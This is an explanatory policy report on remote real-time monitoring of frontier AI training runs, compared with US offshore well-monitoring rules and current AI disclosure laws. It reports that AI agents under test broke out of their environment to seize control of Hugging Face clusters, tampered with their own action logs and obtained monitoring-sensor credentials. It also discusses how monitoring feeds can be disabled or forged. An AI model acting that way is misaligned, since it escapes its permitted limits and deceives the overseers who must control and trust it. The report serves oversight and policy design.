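# Government telemetry and remote real-time monitoring of large AI training runs

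## Training runs, telemetry and what a regulator would want to know

Remote monitoring of AI training is a proposed form of regulation in which a government agency would receive measurements from an AI developer's computers while a model is being trained. It would apply to frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. The oil industry offers a partial precedent, as United States rules require operators to monitor certain risky offshore wells in real time. As of December 2026, no government appears to receive live training data of this kind from an AI developer. Several of the necessary parts exist, mostly inside AI companies or as research prototypes.

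### How a frontier training run proceeds

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A training run is the computation that produces or changes the weights.

Training takes place on a cluster, a large group of specialised chips connected by a fast network called the interconnect. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts standard connections in modern data centres at 400 gigabits per second or more, thousands of times the speed of a household line. The chips need that speed because they are all changing the same model. At each step they process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's error, pool their results and update the model before the next step begins. Shavit (2023), in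 *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described runs of thousands or millions of such updates, on hundreds or thousands of chips, over weeks or months.

Most of the computing usually goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token, across an enormous body of writing. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the standard estimate is

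C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. (The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out the correction.) Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. The research organisation Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run, and finds that the computing behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The totals matter to governments because several laws attach duties to a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer must do something.

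The length of training runs has also grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Chips and methods improve while a run is in progress, so a developer planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to start later with better tools. Epoch AI estimates that runs will reach that length around 2027, with an uncertainty interval of 2025 to 2029.

After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it learns from attempts at tasks. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop. Copies of the model attempt a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and each attempt leaves a record. A scoring system then gives the attempt a reward, which may be based on human preferences, another model's judgement or whether the repaired program passes its tests. A separate part of the cluster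 adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, and the updated model attempts more tasks.

Reinforcement learning differs from pretraining in a way that matters for monitoring but that the FLOP count does not capture. In pretraining the model only predicts text, but in reinforcement learning the unfinished model may run code, use software tools and send network requests inside a test environment that the developer has tried to isolate. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a run can continue without reliably improving the model, because each update changes the attempts the model learns from next. A regulator can therefore tell little from chip activity about what the model is learning.

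Throughout the run, the developer saves copies of the model's current weights, called checkpoints. They allow training to resume after a hardware failure, and staff can test them separately while the run continues. An evaluator needs a checkpoint to find out what the model can do, but a checkpoint is also what a thief would take.

Developers can pause training runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, then restarted it on 28 August. A regulator who knows only a run's start date and planned size can be wrong about its current state within weeks.

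### Reports, audits, inspections and feeds

Telemetry means measurements that a system collects automatically and sends elsewhere for someone to read. In a training cluster, it could include the power the chips draw, the traffic between them, the model's error as training proceeds, and alerts from software that monitors the model's actions. A feed is a continuing stream of such telemetry to a regulator or its agent. It is one of four ways a regulator can learn about a run.

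In a report, the developer describes its own activity, either on a schedule or when an event requires it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes, among other duties, that companies notify the government before each frontier run. The paper describes the burden as low because only a few companies could carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year.

In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's records and controls against a standard. Six American companies have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

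In an inspection, officials examine the evidence themselves. Under Shavit's design, for example, chips would occasionally log traces of the weights held in their memory, and inspectors would later analyze a random sample of chips to check whether a forbidden run had taken place in the past few months.

A telemetry feed gives a regulator data without a request or a visit, but it contains only what somebody decided beforehand to measure, whereas an inspector can ask about something nobody expected. This limitation of feeds is serious in a field whose methods change every few months, and it is a reason to use a feed in addition to the other three.

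Real-time monitoring shortens the delay between an event and the regulator's knowledge of it. If an event happens at a random time, the average delay is six or seven weeks with quarterly reports and fifteen minutes with a reading every half hour. *Traccia* (2026), a paper on a governance platform for AI systems, argues more broadly for continuous evidence because compliance methods are mostly static and tests carried out in advance cannot guarantee how an AI agent will behave later.

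The wait for data is only part of the delay, though. Somebody must also notice the reading, understand it and decide what to do. A faster feed doesn't shorten those stages, which can easily take longer than the transmission.

### Five questions and how soon each needs an answer

A regulator could want a feed to answer any of five questions:

1. Is a large run under way?
2. Is it the run that the developer declared?
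3. Is the model gaining dangerous abilities?
4. Is the model acting outside its permitted environment?
5. Are the weights secure?

An answer is useful if it arrives in time to prevent something irreversible. By that standard, the five questions have very different deadlines.

A regulator can usually wait some days to learn that a large run is under way. Suppose a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP proceeds at a steady rate for 100 days. It passes 10^26 FLOP on day 20, and a regulator who learns of this a week later still has 73 days to act before the run ends. It is harder to determine correctly that the computing is AI training. A big cluster draws a great deal of power, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. Researchers are working on finer signals, such as the chip measurements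 in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

To check a run against its declaration, a verifier has to look at what the chips are computing. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A verifier with the right access could establish the total computing used, properties of the training data, the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, and the model's scores on chosen tests. Getting this information within days is probably good enough here too, or perhaps within a week or two for a long run. The check must be finished by the end of the run because, as Shavit observes, once a model exists in breach of a rule, its weights can be copied undetectably.

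How soon a regulator can learn about a model's dangerous abilities depends mainly on how long testing takes. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that its model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattack, and said on 1 September that it believed Astra had. The confirmation took 25 days of further evaluation, and a feed that delivered each result within a second would hardly have shortened it. OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra as soon as it judged the level possible, and a regulator would likewise want to hear of the first suspicion as well as the final conclusion. Tests can also miss problems that appear in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, which occurred during limited internal use of a model. For dangerous abilities, it is useful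 to report results within days to a few weeks, ideally before the next stage of training or before staff begin to use the model widely.

A model that acts outside its permitted environment leaves far less time to respond. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents gained administrator control across several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours, according to the software developer Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. A daily summary would have come too late to stop the takeover. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until about a week after the attack, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

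OpenAI has since set itself a target, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces a concern. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, about an hour after the system first surfaced the concern. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

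Theft of the weights can be quicker still. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B fills about 810 gigabytes. Copying it out takes 18 hours at 100 megabits per second and 11 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A thief can make the transfer harder to detect by slowing it down, but this gives the defenders more time. An alarm may save the weights if it comes before the copying finishes, but after that it can only start a search for them. To be of much use, it has to reach someone who can cut the connection within minutes, and that person will almost certainly work for the developer. A regulator who also received the alarm could use it mainly to check whether the developer responded.

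### The working parts of a feed

Every telemetry feed needs five working parts, in this order: a sensor, a proof of authenticity, a link, a reader and the power to act. Any one of them can fail while the other four work. If each worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 77% of the time.

The sensor, which takes the measurement, may be a power meter, a counter on a chip or a program that examines the model's actions. It can break or give false alarms, but the simplest failure is that nobody installed it in the right place. OpenAI says that before August 2026 it concentrated its monitoring on the runs it thought riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models used tools.

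Proof of authenticity lets the regulator trust that a reading came from the stated machine and that nobody altered it on the way. One form is attestation, in which hardware cryptographically signs a statement about what it is or what it is running. Both the developer and the model might have a motive to falsify readings. Forlini reports that the agents in the July attack put considerable effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions. They also obtained credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An intruder with such credentials might be able to disable a sensor and forge its readings at the same time, so the assumption of independent failures is optimistic.

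The monitoring link is everything the feed passes through between the developer's cluster and the regulator's screen or database. An attacker may try to use it to get into the cluster. The feed may also stop, and the regulator could not tell from its end whether the network had failed or the developer had unplugged the equipment. The regulator would have to decide beforehand how long a gap it will tolerate.

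The reader is the person or program that interprets the incoming telemetry. Readers miss things, especially when most alarms are false. OpenAI conceded after the July attack that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Finally, a regulator needs the power to act. That requires legal authority to demand an explanation or order a pause, and someone at the developer who will carry out the order at any hour. In the same episode, OpenAI let the run continue after a warning. The agents had broken into one of its internal services before the attack on Hugging Face, and a monitoring tool flagged the activity on 27 June, according to the security news outlet CyberScoop. OpenAI took the service offline only after the service failed on 4 July.

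## What the offshore drilling regulator receives from rigs

United States rules require oil companies to collect live data from certain offshore wells. The data goes to the company, whose own staff monitor it, and the regulator can see it by asking. This is closer to an inspection that officials could carry out from a desk than to a continuous feed.

The regulator is the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), part of the US Interior Department. On 10 July 2026 the department merged BSEE with the bureau that leases the seabed to form the Marine Minerals Administration. The department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps all existing rules in force, and they still refer to BSEE.

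### From the Deepwater Horizon to a monitoring duty

On 20 April 2010, a well in the Gulf of Mexico had a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas, beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and 134 million gallons (about 500 million litres) of oil spread over 43,300 square miles of sea. These figures come from BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), the regulation usually called the well control rule.

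Several official bodies investigated the disaster and recommended changes. The Interior Department's inspector general also recommended that the regulator look into electronic access to rig data. At the time, one agency both regulated offshore drilling and collected revenue from it. The department broke up that agency, partly because of this conflict of interest, and BSEE took over safety in October 2011.

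Accidents continued at about the old rate. BSEE counted eight losses of well control in 2013 and seven in 2014. One of the 2013 cases ended in an explosion and a fire that burned for more than 72 hours and destroyed the rig, though all 44 workers escaped. BSEE attributed the accident partly to equipment failure and partly to the crew's inability to identify critical signs that they were losing control of the well. Better instruments do not solve the second problem, but it may help if somebody away from the rig is looking at the same readings.

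BSEE proposed new well control rules in April 2015 and published the final version on 29 April 2016. Real-time monitoring was one of six subjects on which the final rule differed significantly from the proposal. Most of the rule took effect that July, but BSEE gave operators until 29 April 2019 to comply with the monitoring duty. (An operator is the company responsible for a well.)

BSEE published a revised rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019), on 15 May 2019, sixteen days after the compliance date. The revised monitoring section prescribes less detail and relies more on plans that operators write themselves, but it still requires them to gather and monitor the data. A further revision in 2023 dealt mainly with blowout preventers and did not change the monitoring duty.

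### Who watches, and what the regulator can see

The general monitoring duty, section 250.724 of the offshore regulations, covers only the riskier wells. It applies where the blowout preventer (BOP) sits on the seabed or on a floating platform, or where the well is under very high pressure and temperature (above 15,000 pounds per square inch and 350°F), according to BSEE's *Summary of OESI Report* (2017). A BOP is a stack of heavy valves on top of a well that can seal it in an emergency. The duty covers drilling and later work such as repairing a well or closing it down.

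A separate rule covers exploratory drilling in the Arctic. It is short, and its wording makes the division of labour clear. According to eCFR's *What are the real-time monitoring requirements for Arctic OCS exploratory drilling operations?* (2016), from the online edition of the federal code, the operator must gather and monitor data on

- the system that controls the BOP;
- the equipment that handles the well's fluids on the rig;
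- conditions down the well, if the operator has installed sensors there.

The monitoring system must be independent, automatic and continuous. The operator must transmit data onshore as it gathers them, except during interruptions it could not foresee or prevent. Qualified staff onshore must be able to monitor the data and contact the rig. The operator must store the data afterwards. The rule's only provision for BSEE is access to the data onshore "upon request".

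Section 250.724 covers the same three systems and also requires the operator to make its data available to BSEE on request. Neither rule requires a company to send BSEE a continuous stream or requires BSEE to have anyone watching. BSEE describes monitoring as a way for onshore staff to help the crew, and says it should not shift responsibility for the well from the rig to the shore.

Each operator must write a monitoring plan, which contains much of the practical detail. The plan describes what data the operator collects, how the data reach the shore, who monitors them and what qualifications those people have. It must also cover what the operator will do if the monitoring or the communications fail, though the rules do not fix how long a gap in the data is tolerable.

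BSEE suggested a simple way for operators to give outsiders access to their readings. An operator could issue an outside party credentials for the data store where it already keeps the readings, and that party could query the store when it wanted data. BSEE had in mind periods such as a pressure test or an emergency in the well. It wanted a method that did not require visits to company monitoring centres, because many operators do not have one.

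Polling takes few resources, and the regulator doesn't have to receive enormous amounts of uneventful data. But an official must know when to look, which usually means that the operator has announced a test or reported a problem. The official also sees only what is in the operator's store, so if a sensor was faulty or someone altered the readings before they reached the store, the query will return the wrong numbers.

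### What the data consists of

The well control rule names the systems that an operator must monitor but does not list the readings. BSEE left them out because, it argued, a fixed list would lock in particular technology, while operators could adapt a general requirement to their own wells. It referred operators to a report from the Ocean Energy Safety Institute (OESI), a research body then based at Texas A&M University, for a more detailed list.

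The OESI report recommended monitoring eleven kinds of event or condition, including BOP tests, cementing and a floating rig's ability to hold its position, and listed the minimum readings for each. The main readings concern the drilling fluid, known as mud. Pumps push the mud down the inside of the drill pipe, and it returns to the rig through the space between the pipe and the rock, carrying the cuttings. It then collects in tanks called pits.

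| Type of reading | What the operator measures | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Pressure at the pumps, in the well, and during tests of pipe, cement and BOP | Whether each barrier holds, and whether pressure in the well is within safe limits |
| Volume | Mud in the pits and tanks; cement pumped | Whether the well is gaining or losing fluid |
| Flow rate | Mud entering and leaving the well | The same, often sooner |
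| Density | Weight of the mud and cement | Whether the column of fluid is heavy enough |
| BOP status | Whether the controls are available and communicating, and the state of each valve | Whether the BOP could close if the crew needed it |
| Metadata | Calibration, labels and sampling frequency | How far to trust the other readings |

The last row matters because a pressure of 50 can't be interpreted without its unit, the sensor's location and the date the sensor was last checked. BSEE wanted this information to accompany the data, along with the operator's own interpretation, such as a comparison of the planned and actual cement jobs. Otherwise, an outside reader would have the numbers without knowing what the crew had been trying to do.

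Common data formats also help. BSEE assumed that operators would use WITS and WITSML, two industry standards for exchanging well data. A program written to read one company's pit volumes can then read another's with little change, so a regulator overseeing dozens of companies does not need a separate system for each.

### A gas influx

The clearest danger sign in drilling is fluid entering the well from the surrounding rock, called an influx or kick. The physics is simple enough to work through with invented but realistic numbers.

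The weight of the mud keeps gas and oil in the rock. At the bottom of a column of fluid, the pressure is

p = ρ × g × h,

where ρ is the density of the fluid, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the vertical depth. Suppose the mud has a density of 1,400 kilograms per cubic metre and the well is 4,000 metres deep. The pressure at the bottom is then 1,400 × 9.81 × 4,000, or about 54.9 megapascals, which is roughly 540 times the pressure of the atmosphere. While the pumps run, friction in the moving mud adds perhaps another 1 megapascal, for a total of 55.9.

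Now the drill enters a layer of rock that holds gas at 57 megapascals. The gas is at a higher pressure than the mud, so it flows into the well and pushes mud out at the top. If the pumps send 2,000 litres a minute down the pipe, the crew might see 2,150 litres a minute coming back. The extra volume in the pits after a time t is

ΔV = (flow out − flow in) × t,

which comes to 1,500 litres after ten minutes.

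The inflow gets worse if nobody acts, because gas expands as it rises and has less mud above it. At half the pressure it takes up about twice the space, and near the surface it can occupy hundreds of times its original volume. The expanding gas pushes out more mud, so the remaining column weighs less, the pressure at the bottom falls, and gas enters faster.

A crew that notices early can stop the pumps, check whether the well still flows by itself, and close the BOP. It can then bring the gas out under control and replace the mud with a heavier one. Balancing 57 megapascals at this depth takes a density of about 1,450 kilograms per cubic metre. Mud that is too heavy will crack the rock and escape into the cracks, so less comes out of the well than went in. The drilling margin is the range of pressures that keeps gas out of the well without cracking the rock. A difference between the flow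 rates into and out of the well, in either direction, is a warning that the pressure may have left this range.

A floating rig moves with the sea, which disturbs the level in the pits and can cause false alarms. So can wellbore breathing, in which some rock takes in mud while the pumps run and releases it when they stop. This can look much like an influx. Instruments also drift. If the meter on the returning mud reads 5% low in this example, it will show about 2,043 litres a minute instead of 2,150. The apparent gain falls from 150 litres a minute to 43, so the meter will take 35 minutes to register a gain that took ten. The pits will still have gained 1,500 litres after ten minutes. Someone who has both measurements can see that they disagree and that one of the instruments is wrong.

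A regulator can use drilling data without trusting the operator's account of the well. If more liquid keeps coming out than goes in, and the instruments are sound, the extra liquid must have a source. The cause may be harmless, but the operator has to be able to explain it. An AI training run offers few readings of this kind. For instance, a steady fall in the model's error shows that training is going well, but the developer would see the same fall whether or not the model was gaining a dangerous ability.

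The example also shows that a regulator could do little in the moment. An official who checked the data once an hour would, on average, learn of the influx half an hour after it began. By then the well would have gained several thousand litres, even if the influx had not accelerated. Only the crew can respond quickly enough. The official's access is more useful for finding out later whether the crew responded, or whether the same warning keeps appearing on one company's wells.

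### How the industry and BSEE have used monitoring

The oil industry had monitored wells remotely since the early 1980s, but BSEE found in 2017 that some operators had run comprehensive programmes for many years while others had not made monitoring part of their normal work. All of them used at least a basic form of it.

BSEE also sought advice from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. A committee took evidence from operators, contractors and regulators for *Application of Remote Real-Time Monitoring to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (Special Report 322, 2016). The report also found that practices varied widely, and it favoured requirements that depend on the risk and complexity of the well over a single rule for every company. That seems sensible for drilling, because a simple well in shallow water and a deep one under extreme pressure present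 very different dangers, while constant monitoring from shore costs money for both.

If each company chooses its own readings and thresholds, though, officials will find it harder to compare companies or to run one automatic check across all of them. BSEE seems to have recognised this, since it encouraged the industry to agree on a common approach through guidance or a new standard.

BSEE's own use of the data is much less clear. In 2017 it said this was still under development, with several initiatives under way. It hoped that its engineers and inspectors would carry out some inspections and audits remotely and concentrate on critical operations and equipment. It also wanted to study stored data for lessons to share across the industry. There appears to be no later public account of BSEE doing these things routinely, or of its officials following wells live. BSEE may well make some use of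 the data without reporting it, particularly in accident investigations.

Physical inspection is still the main method. The Interior Department oversees nearly 1,300 offshore structures and carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, or around nine per structure. Under the order that created the new agency, its director must expand and modernise the inspection programme. The order lists several safety reforms since 2010, including stronger BOP standards and independent verification of equipment, but does not mention real-time monitoring.

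In 2017, BSEE referred to "numerous cases" in which operators had used live data, together with computer models of the well, to manage influxes and lost mud. It gave no figures, and those cases came before the monitoring duty took effect. They are evidence that monitoring can help a company that wants to use it, but they do not show whether wells become safer when a rule compels a reluctant company to install it.

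A statistical answer would be hard to get because serious incidents are rare. If monitoring reduced losses of well control by a third, from 7.5 a year to 5, a single year's count could not reveal the improvement, because chance alone typically moves the count by two or three (the square root of 7.5 is 2.7). Over three years the expected reduction would be 7.5 incidents, against random variation of nearly five, which is still not conclusive. The amount of drilling also changes from year to year. And the 2016 rule changed BOPs, well design and cementing as well as monitoring, so even a clear fall in accidents would not show which change caused it.

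### Proposals to change the rules in 2026

The Interior Department proposed two sets of changes in 2026, both intended to reduce the burden on the industry. Only one concerns monitoring.

The earlier proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 23 February, would revise the well control rule. When a BOP fails, an operator would have 120 days instead of 90 to begin an investigation. It would no longer have to send failure reports to BSEE if BSEE had named a third party to collect them. Operators would keep the qualifications of their independent checkers on file and produce them when BSEE asked, instead of submitting them as they must now. The monitoring duty would not change. The proposal would save the whole industry an estimated $434,412 over ten years, before discounting.

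These changes are small, but they follow the same pattern as access to live data. The company or a third party keeps the information, and the regulator asks for what it wants. This is less burdensome for everyone, and it works well enough as long as officials know what to ask for. A regulator that receives reports by default may notice a problem it would never have thought to ask about.

The second proposal, which the Interior Department (2026) published on 6 August, would modify the real-time monitoring requirements for BOPs in the Arctic. President Trump ordered a review of the Arctic rule in 2017. The department proposed revisions in December 2020 but withdrew them in June 2021, after the change of administration. In a letter to tribal leaders about the new attempt to revise the rule, BSEE (2026) listed monitoring among the topics to consider in addition to the 2020 changes.

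Future rules are likely to set fewer fixed requirements. Holland & Hart's *Interior Proposes Revisions to Streamline Arctic Offshore Drilling* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists BOP monitoring among the areas where operators could gain flexibility. The department says that drilling technology has advanced since 2016 and that much of the existing framework would remain. Environmental organisations object that the proposal as a whole would weaken safeguards.

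Neither proposal appeared to be final in early September 2026. The *Regulatory Tracker* from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme still listed the well control changes as a proposal in August, and the public had until 5 October to comment on the Arctic proposal. The 2016 wording, including BSEE's right of access on request, applies until a final rule replaces it.

### Why monitoring was workable offshore

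Drillers everywhere measure pressure, volume, flow and density in units that any petroleum engineer understands, and the industry already had standard formats for exchanging the results. BSEE's rule could therefore name three systems and leave the rest to the operators. A regulator that tried the same with AI developers might receive very different data from each, because the companies have no comparable agreement on which measurements of a training run matter for safety.

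The danger signs were also known in advance. Engineers had learned, partly from physics and partly from a long record of accidents, why a well gains fluid and what usually happens next. A company could therefore set an alarm on the difference between the flow into and out of the well, and train staff to respond. Some signs of trouble in AI training are nearly as clear, such as an unfinished model making network connections from an environment that is supposed to be sealed. But there is no such alarm threshold for the gradual growth of a dangerous ability.

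Finally, operators were already collecting much of the data for their own reasons. Live readings help them drill faster and avoid damaging expensive equipment, so their interests largely overlap with the regulator's. For many operators, the rule meant sending existing readings ashore, storing them properly and giving officials access, and BSEE still gave them three years to comply. AI developers likewise already collect the ordinary measurements of a run, because they need them to train a model. They have had less commercial reason to watch for a model that misbehaves during training, which may help explain the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring before August 2026.

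## What governments are told about training runs today

Governments learn about training runs from notices, occasional reports and tests of models that are finished or nearly finished. The European Union and some American states require such disclosures by law. The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the only order that had required developers to report to it on training.

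### Disclosure rules compared

| Regime | What the developer discloses | When and how often | Does it arrive during training? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That a model has reached or will reach 10^25 FLOP; documents on request; serious incidents | One notice per model, within two weeks; the rest on request or after an event | The notice should arrive before the run or early in it | In force, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
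| US Executive Order 14110 | Planned and current training above 10^26 FLOP, security measures, safety test results | "On an ongoing basis" | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US reporting rule proposed in 2024 | Runs above 10^26 FLOP under way or planned for the next six months | Quarterly | Usually | Never adopted |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical safety incidents; a public report on each new model | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets; within 15 days of discovery; at release | Only by coincidence | In force since January 2026 |
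| New York's RAISE Act | A public safety framework; safety incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Only by coincidence | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US order of June 2026 | Access to the model for testing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it | Rarely | Voluntary |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Apparently nothing to the government | No schedule | No | Voluntary |

Among the rules in force, only the European notice regularly gives officials information before a run ends.

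### The European notice

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains these duties.

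The company has two weeks to send the notice, starting when it knows that the model will reach the threshold. In the earlier example of a 100-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer knows this before training starts, because it has reserved 100 days of computing. The run passes the European threshold at the end of day 2, so if the two weeks started only then, the company could wait until day 16 to notify. Erben and colleagues propose that companies notify when they commit resources to pretraining, and they want the Commission to clarify how certain a company must be that it will exceed the threshold.

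After the notice, the Commission receives no regular updates on the run. It can test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Since August 2026 it can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can request documents and information, much as the American offshore regulator can request drilling data, but it must state the purpose of each request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. Officials could perhaps ask for the same figures every week, but they would have to justify every request, and there is no public sign that they have followed a run this way.

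The Act also applies only to companies that place models on the European market. A developer that trained a model elsewhere and kept it for internal use might have no obligations to the Commission.

A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail. Companies that follow it report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days. That deadline is reasonable for explaining what went wrong, but far too slow to stop a theft. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit both the code and California's law.

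### The revoked American order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came closer to continuing oversight of training than any American rule since. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, writing while the order was in force, grouped the order's duties under four headings in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies had to notify the government before a frontier run, describe their physical and cyber security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share safety test results.

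The order asked for this information "on an ongoing basis" but did not set an interval. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports. A company would have told the department about any run above 10^26 FLOP that it was carrying out or planned to begin within six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Officials expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

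With six months' warning, the department would normally have known of a run well before it began. But if a company decided on a 100-day run just after one quarterly filing and began at once, the next filing would be due around day 91. The department would then send its questions, and the answers could arrive after the run had ended. The department had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

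### State laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries may be useful because companies often use a model internally for months before releasing it. But the developer writes the assessment and can replace the default quarterly schedule with another.

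Incident reports arrive faster, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of hacking ability and injured nobody, so it is arguable whether California was entitled to a report.

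New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's model but shortens the general reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 addresses the same frontier risks. According to a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI wants a federal framework similar to SB 315 and wants federal law to override state laws on those risks. Public discussion of SB 315 does not appear to mention a live feed from training runs.

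### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

The Commerce Department has a small centre for testing AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, then renamed it again in 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

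The centre is poorly placed to receive more data. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A new director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information. Supporters of closer ties to the White House think the centre might gain influence and money, but critics fear that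 officials could soften its findings to please the industry.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a second route, run mainly by security agencies. Developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The government cannot approve or block a launch under the arrangement, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

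One phrase in the order covers models still in training. Developers can work with the government to determine whether models "under development" qualify, according to the text quoted by Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A company could therefore choose to bring the government a checkpoint from halfway through a run.

The public does not know how far this arrangement goes in practice. The agencies had until 1 August to design it. Six days later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, with many details still confidential. A confidential agreement could include some data from training, even though no feed has been publicly mentioned. But a federal feed would have to be voluntary under this order, so a developer could presumably disconnect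 it.

In the one-page White House accord of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an outside audit firm and board reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also promised to work to prevent their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the standards "morally binding". By 8 November his administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises, the Associated Press reported.

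### Proposals for more visibility during training

Belfield's proposal is the closest to a live feed. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive ongoing, detailed and anonymised reports on how the centres use their chips. In one version, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The scheme would help show whether a large run is under way, and governments could halt a frontier run that broke the rules, such as one the company had not announced. But Belfield does not specify how often the reports should arrive, so the interval could be anything from a minute to a month.

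In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, and their colleagues set out what governments should do in case AI begins to automate AI research. They want companies to publish much more about how AI is progressing and how much of their own research it already does, but they oppose a legal mandate for those disclosures. They think mandatory publication should concentrate on how companies manage risk. Their transparency proposals therefore rely on documents and incident reports rather than a real-time feed of data from training runs. They also want faster development of technology that lets parties who distrust each other verify claims about AI, which such a feed would need.

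Two bills in Congress would require companies to tell the government about models they have not released. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would extend reporting to models that a company uses only internally, including any that shows without prompting that it can materially speed up AI research. Either bill might lead to a report on a model still in training, but only after somebody at the company had recognised a risk or an incident.

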